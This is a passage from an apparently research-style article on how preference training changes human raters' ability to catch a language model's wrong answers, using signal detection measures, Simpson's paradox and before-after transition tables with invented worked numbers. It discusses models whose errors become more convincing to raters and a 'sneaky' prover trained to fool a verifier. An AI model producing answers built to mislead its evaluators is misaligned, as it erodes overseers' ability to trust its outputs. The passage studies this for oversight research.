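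The discrimination index, d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the peaks. A negative criterion means that raters lean towards approval. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a paper on how language models decide when to act, gives the usual formulas. In the notation used here they are

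d′ = z(t) − z(f)

c = −½ × (z(t) + z(f))

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% about −1. Before training, z(t) is 0.842 and z(f) is −0.524, so d′ is 1.37 and c is −0.16. After training, the values are 1.282 and −0.126, so d′ is 1.41 and c is −0.58. By this measure, raters became much more lenient and stayed as discerning as before.

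Two simpler measures give a different impression. (All the calculations from the running example in this section are new and use its invented numbers.)

| Measure | Before | After | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| d′ | 1.37 | 1.41 | Slightly more discerning |
| c | −0.16 | −0.58 | More lenient |
| t − f | 0.50 | 0.45 | Less discerning |
| t / f | 2.67 | 2.00 | Less discerning |

### Why the measures disagree

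Each measure of discernment rests on an assumption about what happens when raters only become more lenient. Suppose leniency alone raises f from 30% to 45%. Then t would have to rise from 80% to 89% to keep d′ the same, or to 95% to keep t − f the same. To keep t / f the same, raters would have to approve 120% of correct answers, which is impossible. The ratio must therefore fall once f passes 37.5%, however discerning the raters are. The actual value of t, 90%, is slightly above the value that would keep d′ the same and well below the one that would keep t − f the same.

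A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots t against f for raters of constant discernment and varying leniency. Levi, Danino and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da*, a paper on memory research, that using t − f assumes the ROC curve is a straight line, while using d′ assumes the curve produced by two bell curves of equal width. If the assumed shape is wrong, a change in leniency can look like a change in discernment. Levi and colleagues describe earlier simulations in which the chance of such a false finding rose to 100% as the number of participants and trials grew.

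They also describe a case from criminal justice. Researchers used the diagnosticity ratio, which corresponds to t / f, to conclude that eyewitnesses could tell guilty suspects from innocent ones better when they saw the suspects one at a time instead of all together. It later turned out that the ratio mixes discernment with leniency, so it could not support the conclusion.

The simpler measures are still useful. The ratio t / f shows how much an approval should raise someone's confidence in an answer. Before training, the odds that an answer is correct are 1 to 1, and approval raises them to 2.67 to 1. After training, the odds start at 1.5 to 1, and approval doubles them to 3 to 1. Approval is therefore weaker evidence than before, but rejection is stronger, dividing the odds by 5.5 instead of 3.5. The decomposition of approval requires the difference t − f.

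The finding that discernment held steady also depends on the assumption that the two bell curves are equally wide. Levi and colleagues recommend a measure, dₐ, that drops it:

dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × (z(t) − s × z(f))

Here s is the standard deviation of the wrong-answer curve divided by that of the correct-answer curve. If s is 0.8, a typical value in memory experiments, discernment in the running example rises from 1.39 to 1.53. If s is 1.25, it falls from 1.32 to 1.27. The change switches sign at an s of about 1.10, so if wrong answers vary over 10% more than correct ones in how convincing they seem, the raters have become slightly less discerning. That seems quite possible, since wrong answers can range from obvious nonsense to near misses, but we can't tell from a single pair of approval rates.

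### What confidence ratings add

Researchers can estimate s, and check the shape of the curve, if raters state how confident they are. Wen and colleagues' study used five confidence levels, which can yield four pairs of t and f. The first pair comes from counting only 100% as approval, the second from also counting 75%, and so on down to 25%. Each pair shows how the raters would have done with a different threshold.

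Plotting these pairs for both models gives two ROC curves. If the after model's points lie on the before model's curve but further up, the raters have become more lenient. If the after model's curve is lower throughout, they have become less discerning. If the curves cross, discernment has improved at some thresholds and worsened at others, and no single number describes the change well. The method works best when raters use the whole scale. The payments in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment encouraged raters to claim full confidence, which would push the points closer together.

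Small samples can also make d′ infinite: if a rater approves none of ten wrong answers, f is zero. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, describes a common correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of approvals and 1 to the number of answers. The estimate of f then becomes 0.5 / 11, or 4.5%.

### Do explanations make people lenient?

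Preference training often makes a model explain its answers more fully, so experiments that add or remove explanations help show how this affects raters. In most of these experiments, people use an AI's answer to choose their own, and the share whose final answers match the AI's stands in for the approval rate.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight factual yes-or-no questions, each with an answer from a fictional AI system called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong, half came with an explanation, and half came with links to sources, in every combination. The agreement rates below are from the paper, and d′ and c are calculated here from those rates.

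| What accompanied the answer | Agreed when correct | Agreed when wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

Explanations made people more willing to agree with both correct and wrong answers, so their effect was mostly to increase leniency. Sources improved discernment and barely changed the criterion for agreeing. They helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one.

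The negative values of d′ mean that people agreed with wrong answers more often than with correct ones. This happened because the researchers wanted questions that few people could answer unaided, so they kept only those that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. The wrong answer was therefore usually the more plausible one, and the values in the table would probably be different for ordinary questions.

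Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included both the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil and population figures that put the share at about half. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation was inconsistent and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. So a model that learned to avoid such contradictions without correcting its answers would probably raise the false positive rate.

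Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and some also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. People followed the prediction significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. The extremely persuasive explanation had less effect, perhaps because its exaggerated language put them off. Accuracy did not change significantly in any group.

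The researchers then separated the cases where GPT-4o was right from those where it was wrong. With explanations, people followed both correct and wrong predictions more often, and the increase for wrong predictions was as large or larger. This suggests that people became somewhat less discerning as well as more lenient. But this finding was exploratory, and the flat accuracy supports it only weakly. GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time, so if people had followed both kinds of prediction 5 percentage points more often, their accuracy would have risen by only 2 points, which a study of this size could easily miss.

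Explanations can also make people more discerning. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave people questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, with predictions that were right 60% of the time. An explanation written by a language model raised agreement with correct predictions from 62.5% to 89.2%, and raised the share of wrong predictions that people replaced with the correct answer from 27.5% to 47.5%. Each group had only 20 people, but both differences are large. On visual puzzles, the group with such explanations corrected the smallest share of wrong predictions, 16.2%, although differences between the groups were not quite significant. The results may differ between the tasks because a description of a visual pattern is harder to check than a verbal argument about a verbal question.

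In a larger comparison, *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) calculated d′ and c for people who received AI advice in ten datasets, four of which included explanations. Neither measure changed in a consistent direction when explanations were present, so the evidence doesn't support a rule that fuller explanations always make people lenient. The effect seems to depend on whether the explanation contains something people can check.

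### Training for correctness and training for checkability

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) studied how training a model affects people's ability to check its answers. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, they trained models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems. They rewarded one model only for reaching the correct final answer. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became almost unreadable.

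The alternative was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier, which learned to predict whether solutions were correct. The prover was then rewarded for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and with wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. In the next round, a new verifier also learned from those deceptive solutions, which made the same tricks less effective. The researchers repeated this for several rounds.

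OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) describes a test in which 75 contractors judged solutions, with at most 45 seconds for each. Each contractor saw equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions from each stage of training. The researchers excluded four contractors whose judgements were no better than chance and collected 15,983 judgements. People made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the model trained only for correctness as on less optimised ones. When training used the prover-verifier game, people judged the helpful model's solutions about as accurately as before training, and the model achieved about half of the gain in correctness that training only for correctness produced.

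Because half of the solutions were correct, the raters' error rate equals (1 − (t − f)) / 2, so a near doubling of errors means that t − f fell. Unlike in the running example, there is no sign that greater leniency was the main cause, since the solutions had become difficult to follow. But the error rate combines wrong approvals with wrong rejections, so we can't tell from it how much f rose. The time limit probably also contributed, because raters had to read longer solutions in the same 45 seconds.

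The experiment most like ordinary preference training rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its answer was correct. People's accuracy did not change significantly over the rounds. However, this was a pilot study in which ten people judged the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result.

The helpful model is correct less often than the model trained for correctness alone, a gap known as the "legibility tax". Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding it by training one model to solve problems and another to rewrite the solutions for readers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries this and reports solutions that are easier to check with no loss of accuracy, but leaves testing with human readers to future work.

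### When leniency is warranted

Leniency is not always a fault. If a model used to be right half the time and is now right 90% of the time, a doubtful-looking answer is more likely to be correct than before, and a sensible rater should approve more such answers. The rater will also approve some wrong answers they would have rejected before, so f will rise. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* accordingly defines over-reliance as a threshold that is too lenient for the stakes, and excessive suspicion as one that is too strict.

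The best threshold depends on how common wrong answers are and on the cost of each mistake. A rater should approve an answer if an impression that convincing is at least β times as likely to come from a correct answer as from a wrong one, where

β = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a wrong approval / cost of a wrong rejection)

With two bell curves of equal width, a rater's actual β is e^(d′c), which is 0.81 before training and 0.44 after it in the running example. As correctness rises from 50% to 60%, (1 − p) / p falls from 1 to 0.67. Raters who knew about the improvement and gave the two mistakes the same relative weight as before should therefore have lowered β to 0.54, which would have raised f from 30% to about 40%. Better accuracy could justify about 10 points of the 15-point rise, but the other 5 would require raters to worry less about wrong approvals.

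In some settings people are too strict. In Berger and colleagues' datasets, which range from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting fake videos, the AI was right 77% of the time. When its advice contradicted a person's own view, people accepted correct advice in only 34% of cases and rejected wrong advice in 80%. These rates give a d′ of 0.43 and a strict criterion of +0.63. In every 100 cases, the AI correctly disagreed with the person in 21 and wrongly disagreed in 13. People would therefore have been right in about 17 or 18 of those 34 cases. Always accepting the AI's advice would have made them right in 21, even though it would have raised f to 100% in these disagreements. (These are new calculations from the published rates.)

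### Raters who do not know which model they are judging

Raters can adjust to a model's accuracy only if they know or can guess which model they are judging. If a study mixes answers from both models and hides which model wrote each one, raters expect the same accuracy from both, so warranted leniency cannot explain why they approve more of the preference-trained model's wrong answers.

The criterion can still differ between the models. Signal detection theory locates the threshold relative to the two bell curves, so the formulas give the same result whether raters lower the threshold or both curves move up. Witt, Taylor and colleagues make this point about perception in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*. They reject the common assumption that a change in the criterion without a change in d′ must come from how people decide rather than what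 they perceive.

Mixing the conditions helps separate the two explanations. *How to reward animals based on their subjective percepts* describes the same approach in animal experiments. If different stimuli appear in a mixed order and the animal has no incentive to use a different threshold for each, researchers can reasonably attribute a shift to perception. If raters in the running example judged a blind mixture of answers from both models, their threshold would be the same for both. The answers themselves must then have changed, and it would be misleading to describe the raters as more lenient. Correct answers would seem 0.44 standard deviations more convincing than before, and wrong ones 0.40.

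A shift in the criterion can come from selection alone, so it doesn't show that the model has learned to write more persuasively. Selecting approved answers from the model's answers from before training until approval reaches 72% gives a d′ of 1.31 and a criterion of −0.59, close to the actual values after training, without changing any answer or any rater's standards.

Blinding may also fail. Raters could recognise a model by its style, or learn its accuracy if they see many of its answers in a row and receive feedback. Users outside a study usually know that they have a newer model. They may lower their approval threshold because they expect better answers, and so could miss a larger share of errors than blinded raters do. To measure the effect of expectations, researchers could tell one group of raters the model's true accuracy and leave another group uninformed, then compare the two groups'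 thresholds on the same answers.

The raters in Wen and colleagues' study did not know which model had written an answer, so confidence in an improved model cannot explain the results. In the programming experiment and the question-answering experiment with the task-specific reward, the false positive rate rose, but the estimated true approval rate stayed about the same or fell. If those estimates are right, the raters became less discerning as measured by d′, t − f and t / f.

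## Pooling easy and hard questions

A false positive rate for a whole test can rise even though raters have become better at catching errors on the easy questions and better at catching them on the hard ones. The cause is a change in which questions the model gets wrong. If training removes most of the mistakes on easy questions, the mistakes that remain are mostly on hard ones, and if raters miss more errors there, the overall rate goes up. Anyone who reads a higher rate as a sign that raters are being misled needs to rule this out first. (The worked examples in this section are new calculations from invented numbers.)

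### Simpson's paradox

Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds in every part of a population disappears or reverses in the population as a whole. Simpson (1951), in *The Interpretation of Interaction in Contingency Tables*, gave an artificial example of a medical treatment. Among men, 8 of 13 treated patients survive (62%), compared with 4 of 7 untreated ones (57%). Among women, 12 of 27 treated patients survive (44%), compared with 2 of 5 untreated ones (40%). When the sexes are combined, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated ones survive. The benefit is hidden because women survive less often and make up most of the treated patients but fewer than half of the untreated ones.

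Earlier in the paper, Simpson used the same numbers for an example about playing cards. A baby has played with a pack of cards and left some of them dirty. Among the dirty cards, and among the clean ones, red cards are slightly less likely than black ones to be a king, queen or knave. In the whole pack there is no such difference, and for cards the whole pack obviously gives the sensible answer. For patients, Simpson thought one could hardly reject a treatment that helps both men and women. Since the numbers are identical in both examples, whether to combine the groups must depend on what the groups are and what the question is.

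According to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, Karl Pearson described similar cases in 1899 and Udny Yule did so in 1903, though they and Simpson all reported relationships that vanish rather than reverse. Cohen and Nagel pointed out a reversal in 1934, and Blyth named the paradox in 1972.

### Which figures can reverse

The approval rate for a whole test is a weighted average of the rates for its easy and hard questions. If w is the share of questions that are easy, then

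A = w × A(easy) + (1 − w) × A(hard)

When both models answer the same questions with the same weights, w doesn't change. If approval rises in both groups, it therefore rises overall, by an amount between the two groups' increases. The same is true of correctness, the evaluation error rate and undetected errors per question, because each is a share of all answers.

Pearl's *The Sure-Thing Principle* (2016) states that an action that makes an event more likely in every subgroup must make it more likely overall, provided the action does not change the relative sizes of the subgroups. Preference training cannot change how many questions on a fixed test are hard, but it can easily change what share of the wrong answers are to hard questions. Because wrong answers are the denominator of the false positive rate, f, a rise in f on both easy and hard questions does not guarantee a rise overall. The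 same problem affects the true approval rate, t, whose denominator is the correct answers, and the share of approved answers that are wrong, whose denominator is the approved answers.

A betting game devised by Blyth and analysed by Pearl shows how this happens. A player draws records at random until one has a certain property, then bets that it also has a second property. Measuring f is much like drawing answers until a wrong one turns up, then betting that a rater approved it. Each question is equally likely on any draw, but the player stops only at a wrong answer. Because the two models give wrong answers to different questions, the player stops at different questions for each model.

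*Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) similarly distinguishes between measures of model performance. Accuracy divides by the number of examples, which is fixed, so averaging it example by example gives the overall figure. Precision divides by the number of examples the model marks as positive, which varies with the model, so the average can differ from the overall figure. Precision corresponds to the share of approved answers that are correct.

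### A false positive rate that rises while both groups improve

Suppose a test has 100 easy and 100 hard questions. Each cell gives the value before training, then the value after. The fractions are averages over many such tests.

| | Wrong answers | False positive rate | Undetected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40 → 10 | 20% → 18% | 8 → 1.8 |
| Hard | 60 → 50 | 60% → 57% | 36 → 28.5 |
| All | 100 → 60 | 44% → 50.5% | 44 → 30.3 |

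Raters catch a larger share of the errors in both groups, yet the overall false positive rate rises by 6.5 points. Hard questions accounted for 60% of the wrong answers before training and 83% afterwards. With the new false positive rates of 18% for easy questions and 57% for hard ones, the overall rate exceeds its pre-training level of 44% whenever hard questions account for more than two thirds of the wrong answers. If raters had not improved at all, the overall rate would have reached 53.3%.

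A reversal requires a large gap between the groups. An overall rate always lies between the lowest and highest group rates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) explains that a reversal is therefore impossible if every group's rate after the change is below every group's rate before it. Here the groups differ by about 40 points and the improvements are only 2 and 3 points, so a reversal is possible. The encyclopedia also cites simulations in which at most about 3% of random tables showed a reversal. I would not rely much on that figure for preference training, because the mix of wrong answers shifts whenever training helps one group more than the other.

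The mix of wrong answers can also shift the other way, toward easy questions, and hide a real rise in the false positive rate. Suppose that training leaves the 40 wrong answers to easy questions unchanged and cuts those to hard ones from 60 to 20, while the false positive rate rises to 22% on easy questions and 63% on hard ones. The overall rate then falls from 44% to 35.7%. There is some evidence for a shift in this direction. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. The two models differ in more than preference training, so the comparison shows only that such a shift can happen.

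### A share of approved errors that rises under selection alone

The share of approved answers that are wrong can mislead in the same way. Under the selection model, where training makes approved answers K times as likely relative to rejected ones, this share stays constant for any one question but can change for a whole test. The table applies K = 5 separately to easy and hard questions, which are equally common. The four shares are percentages of all answers in the row's group.

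| | a | b | c | d | Share of approved answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, before | 80 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5.9% |
| Easy, after | 90.9 | 5.7 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 5.9% |
| Hard, before | 10 | 20 | 5 | 65 | 66.7% |
| Hard, after | 22.7 | 45.5 | 2.3 | 29.5 | 66.7% |
| All, before | 45 | 12.5 | 5 | 37.5 | 21.7% |
| All, after | 56.8 | 25.6 | 1.7 | 15.9 | 31.0% |

Selection raised rater approval from 85% to 97% on easy questions, where there was little room for it to rise, and from 30% to 68% on hard questions. Answers to hard questions therefore make up 41% of the approved answers after training, up from 26%, and most approved answers to hard questions are wrong.

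A researcher who saw only the bottom two rows might conclude that the model had learned to write more persuasive errors, since selection is supposed to leave the share unchanged. Splitting the questions by difficulty prevents that mistake in this example. In a real test, questions within the "hard" group also vary in difficulty, so a smaller shift can remain within each group. Best-of-N sampling from the model from before preference training is a safer comparison, because it selects among answers to one question at a time and so produces a similar shift.

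Pooling also makes the selection look weaker than it was. The odds of approval become five times larger in each group but only about 3.5 times larger overall, even though the questions and their weights stay the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a fixed mix prevents this distortion in differences between rates but not in odds ratios. When questions vary in difficulty, an estimate of K from overall approval will therefore tend to be too low.

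### Which figure to trust

Rates within each group are better evidence of whether raters miss more errors than they used to, and in the first example they correctly show a small improvement. The overall rate is a better guide to how often a user will encounter errors. In the selection example, if someone asks equal numbers of easy and hard questions and relies on the approved answers, 31% of those answers will be wrong instead of 22%, even though the share is constant within each group.

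But the overall rate holds only for users whose questions resemble those in the test. About 6% of approved answers would be wrong for a user who asks only easy questions, and two thirds would be wrong for one who asks only hard questions. A developer who knows the mix of questions users ask can reweight each group's four shares to match it and then recalculate the ratio.

We can also compare undetected errors per question before and after training, which doesn't require sorting questions by difficulty. The total is the sum, over all difficulty groups, of each group's wrong answers multiplied by its false positive rate. It can rise only if at least one group has more wrong answers than before or a higher false positive rate. In the running example it rises from 15% to 18%, so either the model got worse at some kind of question or raters approved a larger share of wrong answers in at least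 one group.

The same reasoning limits how much of the running example's 15-point rise in f, from 30% to 45%, a changed mix could explain. If the group rates stayed the same and no group got worse, there could be at most 15 undetected errors in every 100 answers. Dividing by the 40 wrong answers after training gives an f of 37.5%, so the changed mix could account for at most half of the rise.

### Standardising to a fixed mix of wrong answers

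Researchers who want a single figure can hold the mix fixed. They choose a set of shares for easy and hard wrong answers, and use it to average the group rates both before and after training:

standardised f = (easy share × f on easy questions) + (hard share × f on hard questions)

Three reasonable choices give similar results in the first example.

| Mix of wrong answers | Easy share | Before | After | Change |
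|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual mix each time | 40% → 17% | 44.0% | 50.5% | +6.5 points |
| Before-training mix | 40% | 44.0% | 41.4% | −2.6 points |
| After-training mix | 17% | 53.3% | 50.5% | −2.8 points |
| Average of the two mixes | 28% | 48.7% | 46.0% | −2.7 points |

The last row is also the rate part of Kitagawa's decomposition. The change in mix adds 9.2 points and the better group rates subtract 2.7, giving the observed change of 6.5 points.

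The choice of mix matters more when f rises on easy questions and falls on hard ones, because the average can then rise under one mix and fall under another. In that case, the group rates are more informative than any average. Small groups also make the average imprecise. With only 10 wrong answers to easy questions after training, a rate of 18% has a standard error of about 12 points, and the before-training mix gives that rate 40% of the weight. A study with a few hundred questions could not detect a 2-point improvement this way.

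After standardisation, f still depends on more than the raters, because training can remove the most obvious mistakes even within a narrow difficulty group.

### Measuring difficulty without the two models

Question difficulty has to be determined independently of the models being compared. If "easy" meant that the model answered correctly before training, that model would have no wrong answers to easy questions, and there would be no false positive rate to compare. Re-estimating difficulty after training creates a different problem, because moving an item from one group to another can raise the average of both. Pearl discusses this as the Will Rogers phenomenon.

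Suppose there are five equally common kinds of wrong answer. Raters approve 10% and 20% of the answers in the two easy kinds, averaging 15%, and 40%, 60% and 80% in the three hard kinds, averaging 60%. If the model improves on the 40% kind and the researchers relabel it as easy, the averages rise to 23% for the easy kinds and 70% for the hard kinds, although no rater has changed a judgement. The same effect occurs in cancer staging, where better detection moves patients between stages and makes survival look longer in each stage.

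Question difficulty can be estimated from how many other models answer correctly. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, tested whether four language models would abandon a correct answer when told that someone else had chosen a different answer, which was wrong. For each model, they scored a question's difficulty by counting how many of the other three had answered it correctly without that hint, so the model's own answer never affected the score. The score is coarse because it relies on only three models. Questions were "easy" if all three were right and "hard" if none was. On English questions, models switched to the suggested wrong answer 6.6% of the time in the easy group and 27.8% in the hard group, although the second figure has a wide margin of error.

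In a study of preference training, the pool of models used to estimate difficulty should exclude the models from before and after training, and preferably their close relatives, which may share their mistakes. A larger and more varied pool also helps. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EIP*, estimated the difficulty of 35,550 questions from the successes and failures of 30 models, giving more weight to failures by stronger models. Removing any single model hardly changed the ranking of questions. Mixing small and large models cut extreme misestimates by 83% compared with pools of similar-sized models. The scores matched the consensus of human judges 90% of the time, compared with 63% for a simpler ranking. Agreement with individual judges was much lower, often between 50% and 75%, which suggests that people differ considerably about what is hard.

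Asking a model to rate difficulty is less reliable. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports an experiment with a graduate economics exam in which models could identify the very hardest tasks, but their ratings of the rest barely correlated with their own success.

Questions that are hard for people are often, but not always, hard for models. *The Shared Word* (2026) grouped Dutch word puzzles by how many of three human judgements were correct. Models generally did better on the puzzles that people did better on, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human judgements got wrong. It is therefore natural to group questions by other models' success rates when studying correctness, while human ratings are closer to what matters for f.

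Even human ratings of difficulty usually describe how hard a question is to answer, but raters have to check an answer, which can be much easier. Most people may be unable to solve a long anagram, but anyone can check a solution by comparing the letters. The most relevant measure would be how often a separate group of raters misjudges unrelated models' answers to the same question. This costs more because it needs a second round of human judgements.

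### Do people reject more answers to hard questions?

Zhou and colleagues published the best-known study of raters and question difficulty in *Nature* in 2024. It is now mainly of historical interest as evidence about models, because the newest model it tested was a 2023 version of GPT-4 and it excluded models that use tools or elaborate reasoning techniques.

The researchers covered addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical tasks such as reformatting data. They asked people to estimate the chance of success, and used the replies to score every question from 0 to 100, where the score is the percentage of average people expected to fail. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 scores 35, and unscrambling "ngiotuq" scores 50. Each science question already had human ratings. For the other subjects, the researchers extended the estimates to thousands of questions using simple features, such as the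 number of digits to carry in a sum or the number of letters in an anagram. They advise caution about small differences in score.

In a second study, people saw models' answers and marked each as correct, incorrect or avoiding the question, or said they were unsure. Models made more errors as difficulty rose, but people did not reject more answers. They could recognise which questions were hard but still often accepted wrong answers to them. Only easy additions and a wider range of anagrams were close to safe, because their answers are simple to check.

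Most participants were not experts, and specialists might have caught more errors. The study also describes its measure as how frequently people believed an answer was correct when it was not. That sounds closer to undetected errors per question than to f, and the number per question can rise with difficulty just because there are more wrong answers to miss. The results therefore support the claim that people don't become suspicious enough on hard questions, but they don't establish how much f differs between easy and hard ones.

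Newer evidence from automated judges points to a smaller difference in f than the examples above assume. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models judge one another's answers to more than 4,400 problems, and measured difficulty by the models' average success rate. The judges recognised correct answers more reliably on easier problems, but their ability to reject wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty. If human raters behaved like this, a change in the mix of questions would distort t more than f. A model that learned to solve harder problems would then seem to have its correct answers rejected more often.

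That flat trend pools models of different strengths. Weak models produce a disproportionate share of the wrong answers to easy problems, and *Variation in Verification* also reports that their errors are easier to detect. For any one model, errors on easy problems could therefore be harder to catch than the pooled trend suggests.

Recent work with people covers hard questions but doesn't provide the same comparison. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) selected 191 questions on which GPT-5-mini had low confidence and showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. People gained 17.4 points where the model was right and 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain was not statistically significant. So on these hard questions, people benefited mostly by adopting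 the model's correct answers and seldom by catching its errors.

Errors on easy questions may also affect how strictly people judge a model's other answers. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) measured reliance by how much money people would bid after watching an AI system complete a series of tasks. Among people who consumed little AI-generated content, those who had seen five errors on harder tasks bid more than those who had seen five on easier ones. Moderate and heavy consumers showed no such difference. When a model stops making mistakes on easy questions, some users may therefore become less careful about its answers to hard ones.

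## Following each question from before training to after

Grouping questions by difficulty still compares one set of wrong answers with another. If both models answer the same questions, a study can also match their answers one by one and trace each undetected error after training back to the answer the model gave before. In the version of the running example below, a quarter of the undetected errors after training are on questions that the model used to answer correctly.

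### The transition table

The model can answer a question correctly both times, correct an earlier mistake, make a new mistake, or be wrong both times. The verdict on its answers can also go four ways, which makes sixteen cells. The table fills them with invented numbers for 200 questions that reproduce the running example. (All calculations from the running example in this section are new.)

| Before → after | Questions | Approved both times | Newly approved | No longer approved | Rejected both times | Total approved | Change |
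|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 80 | 60 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 64 → 72 | +8 |
| Wrong → right | 40 | 11 | 25 | 1 | 3 | 12 → 36 | +24 |
| Right → wrong | 20 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 3 | 16 → 9 | −7 |
| Wrong → wrong | 60 | 12 | 15 | 6 | 27 | 18 → 27 | +9 |
| All | 200 | 91 | 53 | 19 | 37 | 110 → 144 | +34 |

Raters approve 34 more of the 200 answers after training than before, a rise of 17 percentage points. Most of the increase comes from the 40 questions that the model learned to answer correctly. Raters approved 12 of the model's wrong answers to these questions before training, and they approve 36 of its correct answers after.

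Undetected errors rise from 30 to 36. Corrected answers replaced 12 of the original 30, but raters approved 9 more wrong answers to questions the model got wrong both times, and 9 wrong answers to questions it used to get right. This last group is easy to overlook because total approval in its row falls by 7, from 16 correct answers before training to 9 wrong ones after.

You can't tell from the totals how many undetected errors are new in this sense. Suppose the model had corrected 20 wrong answers and made no new mistakes, and raters had approved correct and wrong answers at the same rates as before. Correctness, approval and the false positive rate would all match the running example, but none of the 36 undetected errors would be on a question the model used to get right. If it had instead corrected all 100 of its wrong answers and made 80 new mistakes, the totals would be the same, but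 all 36 undetected errors would be on questions it used to get right.

New errors matter most to people who already rely on the model, because someone who checked its answer to a routine question last month and found it correct has little reason to check again. On 8 of the 20 questions in the third row, raters approved the correct answer before training and the wrong answer after it. A developer who compared only the raters' verdicts would see no change on those 8 questions.

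The split between the four verdict columns is less reliable than the row totals. If each rater sees a question only once, different people judge its two answers, and a question can lose approval just because the second rater is stricter. Assigning raters at random balances strict and lenient raters across the two models, so these differences don't bias the net change in each row.

### Negative flips

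Machine-learning researchers call a change from right to wrong a negative flip, and they measure how often it happens in at least three ways. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a computer-vision paper, divides the number of flips by all items, which gives 10% in the example. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by the old model's correct answers, which gives 20%. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) adds a measure that divides by the new model's errors, which gives 25%. The first two measures are both called "negative flip rate", so readers comparing papers have to check which one each uses.

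Negative flips are common even when a new version is better overall. Sheng and Lu studied updates to small open models such as Llama and Qwen. On one set of short programming problems, the old versions had solved between 121 and 296, and each new version failed between 17 and 40 of those its predecessor had solved. All the new versions were more accurate on average across the study's tests.

Difficulty only partly explains which questions broke. The researchers paired questions that later flipped with questions that stayed correct, and compared the old model's confidence on each. It had been less confident on the flipped question 74–84% of the time on a multiple-choice test, but only 44–64% of the time on a programming test. Chance would give 50%. Sorting questions by difficulty would therefore be a poor way to find new errors in programs, so researchers have to compare the answers from before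 and after training directly.

*MUSCLE* (2024) proposes a way to reduce negative flips, which are questions a model answers correctly before an update and incorrectly after it. It found more of them in updates that improved performance less. An unchanged rate of correct answers, as in the study by Wen and colleagues, therefore doesn't show that the model kept giving the same answers.

These studies compare successive releases, which can differ in much more than preference training, so their rates only roughly indicate its effect. They also measure correctness without asking people to judge the answers, so they do not show how many of the new errors a rater would miss.

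### Measuring false positives only where both models are wrong

Wen and colleagues computed the false positive rate only on both-wrong questions, "to ensure a fair comparison". In the running example these are the 60 questions in the fourth row, where approval of wrong answers rises from 30% to 45%. Both rates cover the same questions, so a change in the mix of easy and hard questions cannot produce the rise. The ordinary false positive rate is computed on 100 wrong answers before training and 80 after, and only 60 questions are in both sets.

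Questions that both models get wrong tend to be hard, so the result may not hold for the easier questions that make up much of ordinary use. Restricting the comparison to these questions also excludes every new error. If raters had approved 14 of the 20 new wrong answers instead of 9, the false positive rate across all wrong answers would have reached 51%, but the both-wrong rate would still be 45%.

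The comparison measures different things for different kinds of task. The question-answering experiments had only two options, so if the before and after models are both wrong on a question, they must have chosen the same answer. Only their arguments for it can differ, so a rise in approval means that raters found the after model's arguments more convincing. With four options, one model could pick an absurd answer and the other a plausible one, so the answer itself could also affect approval.

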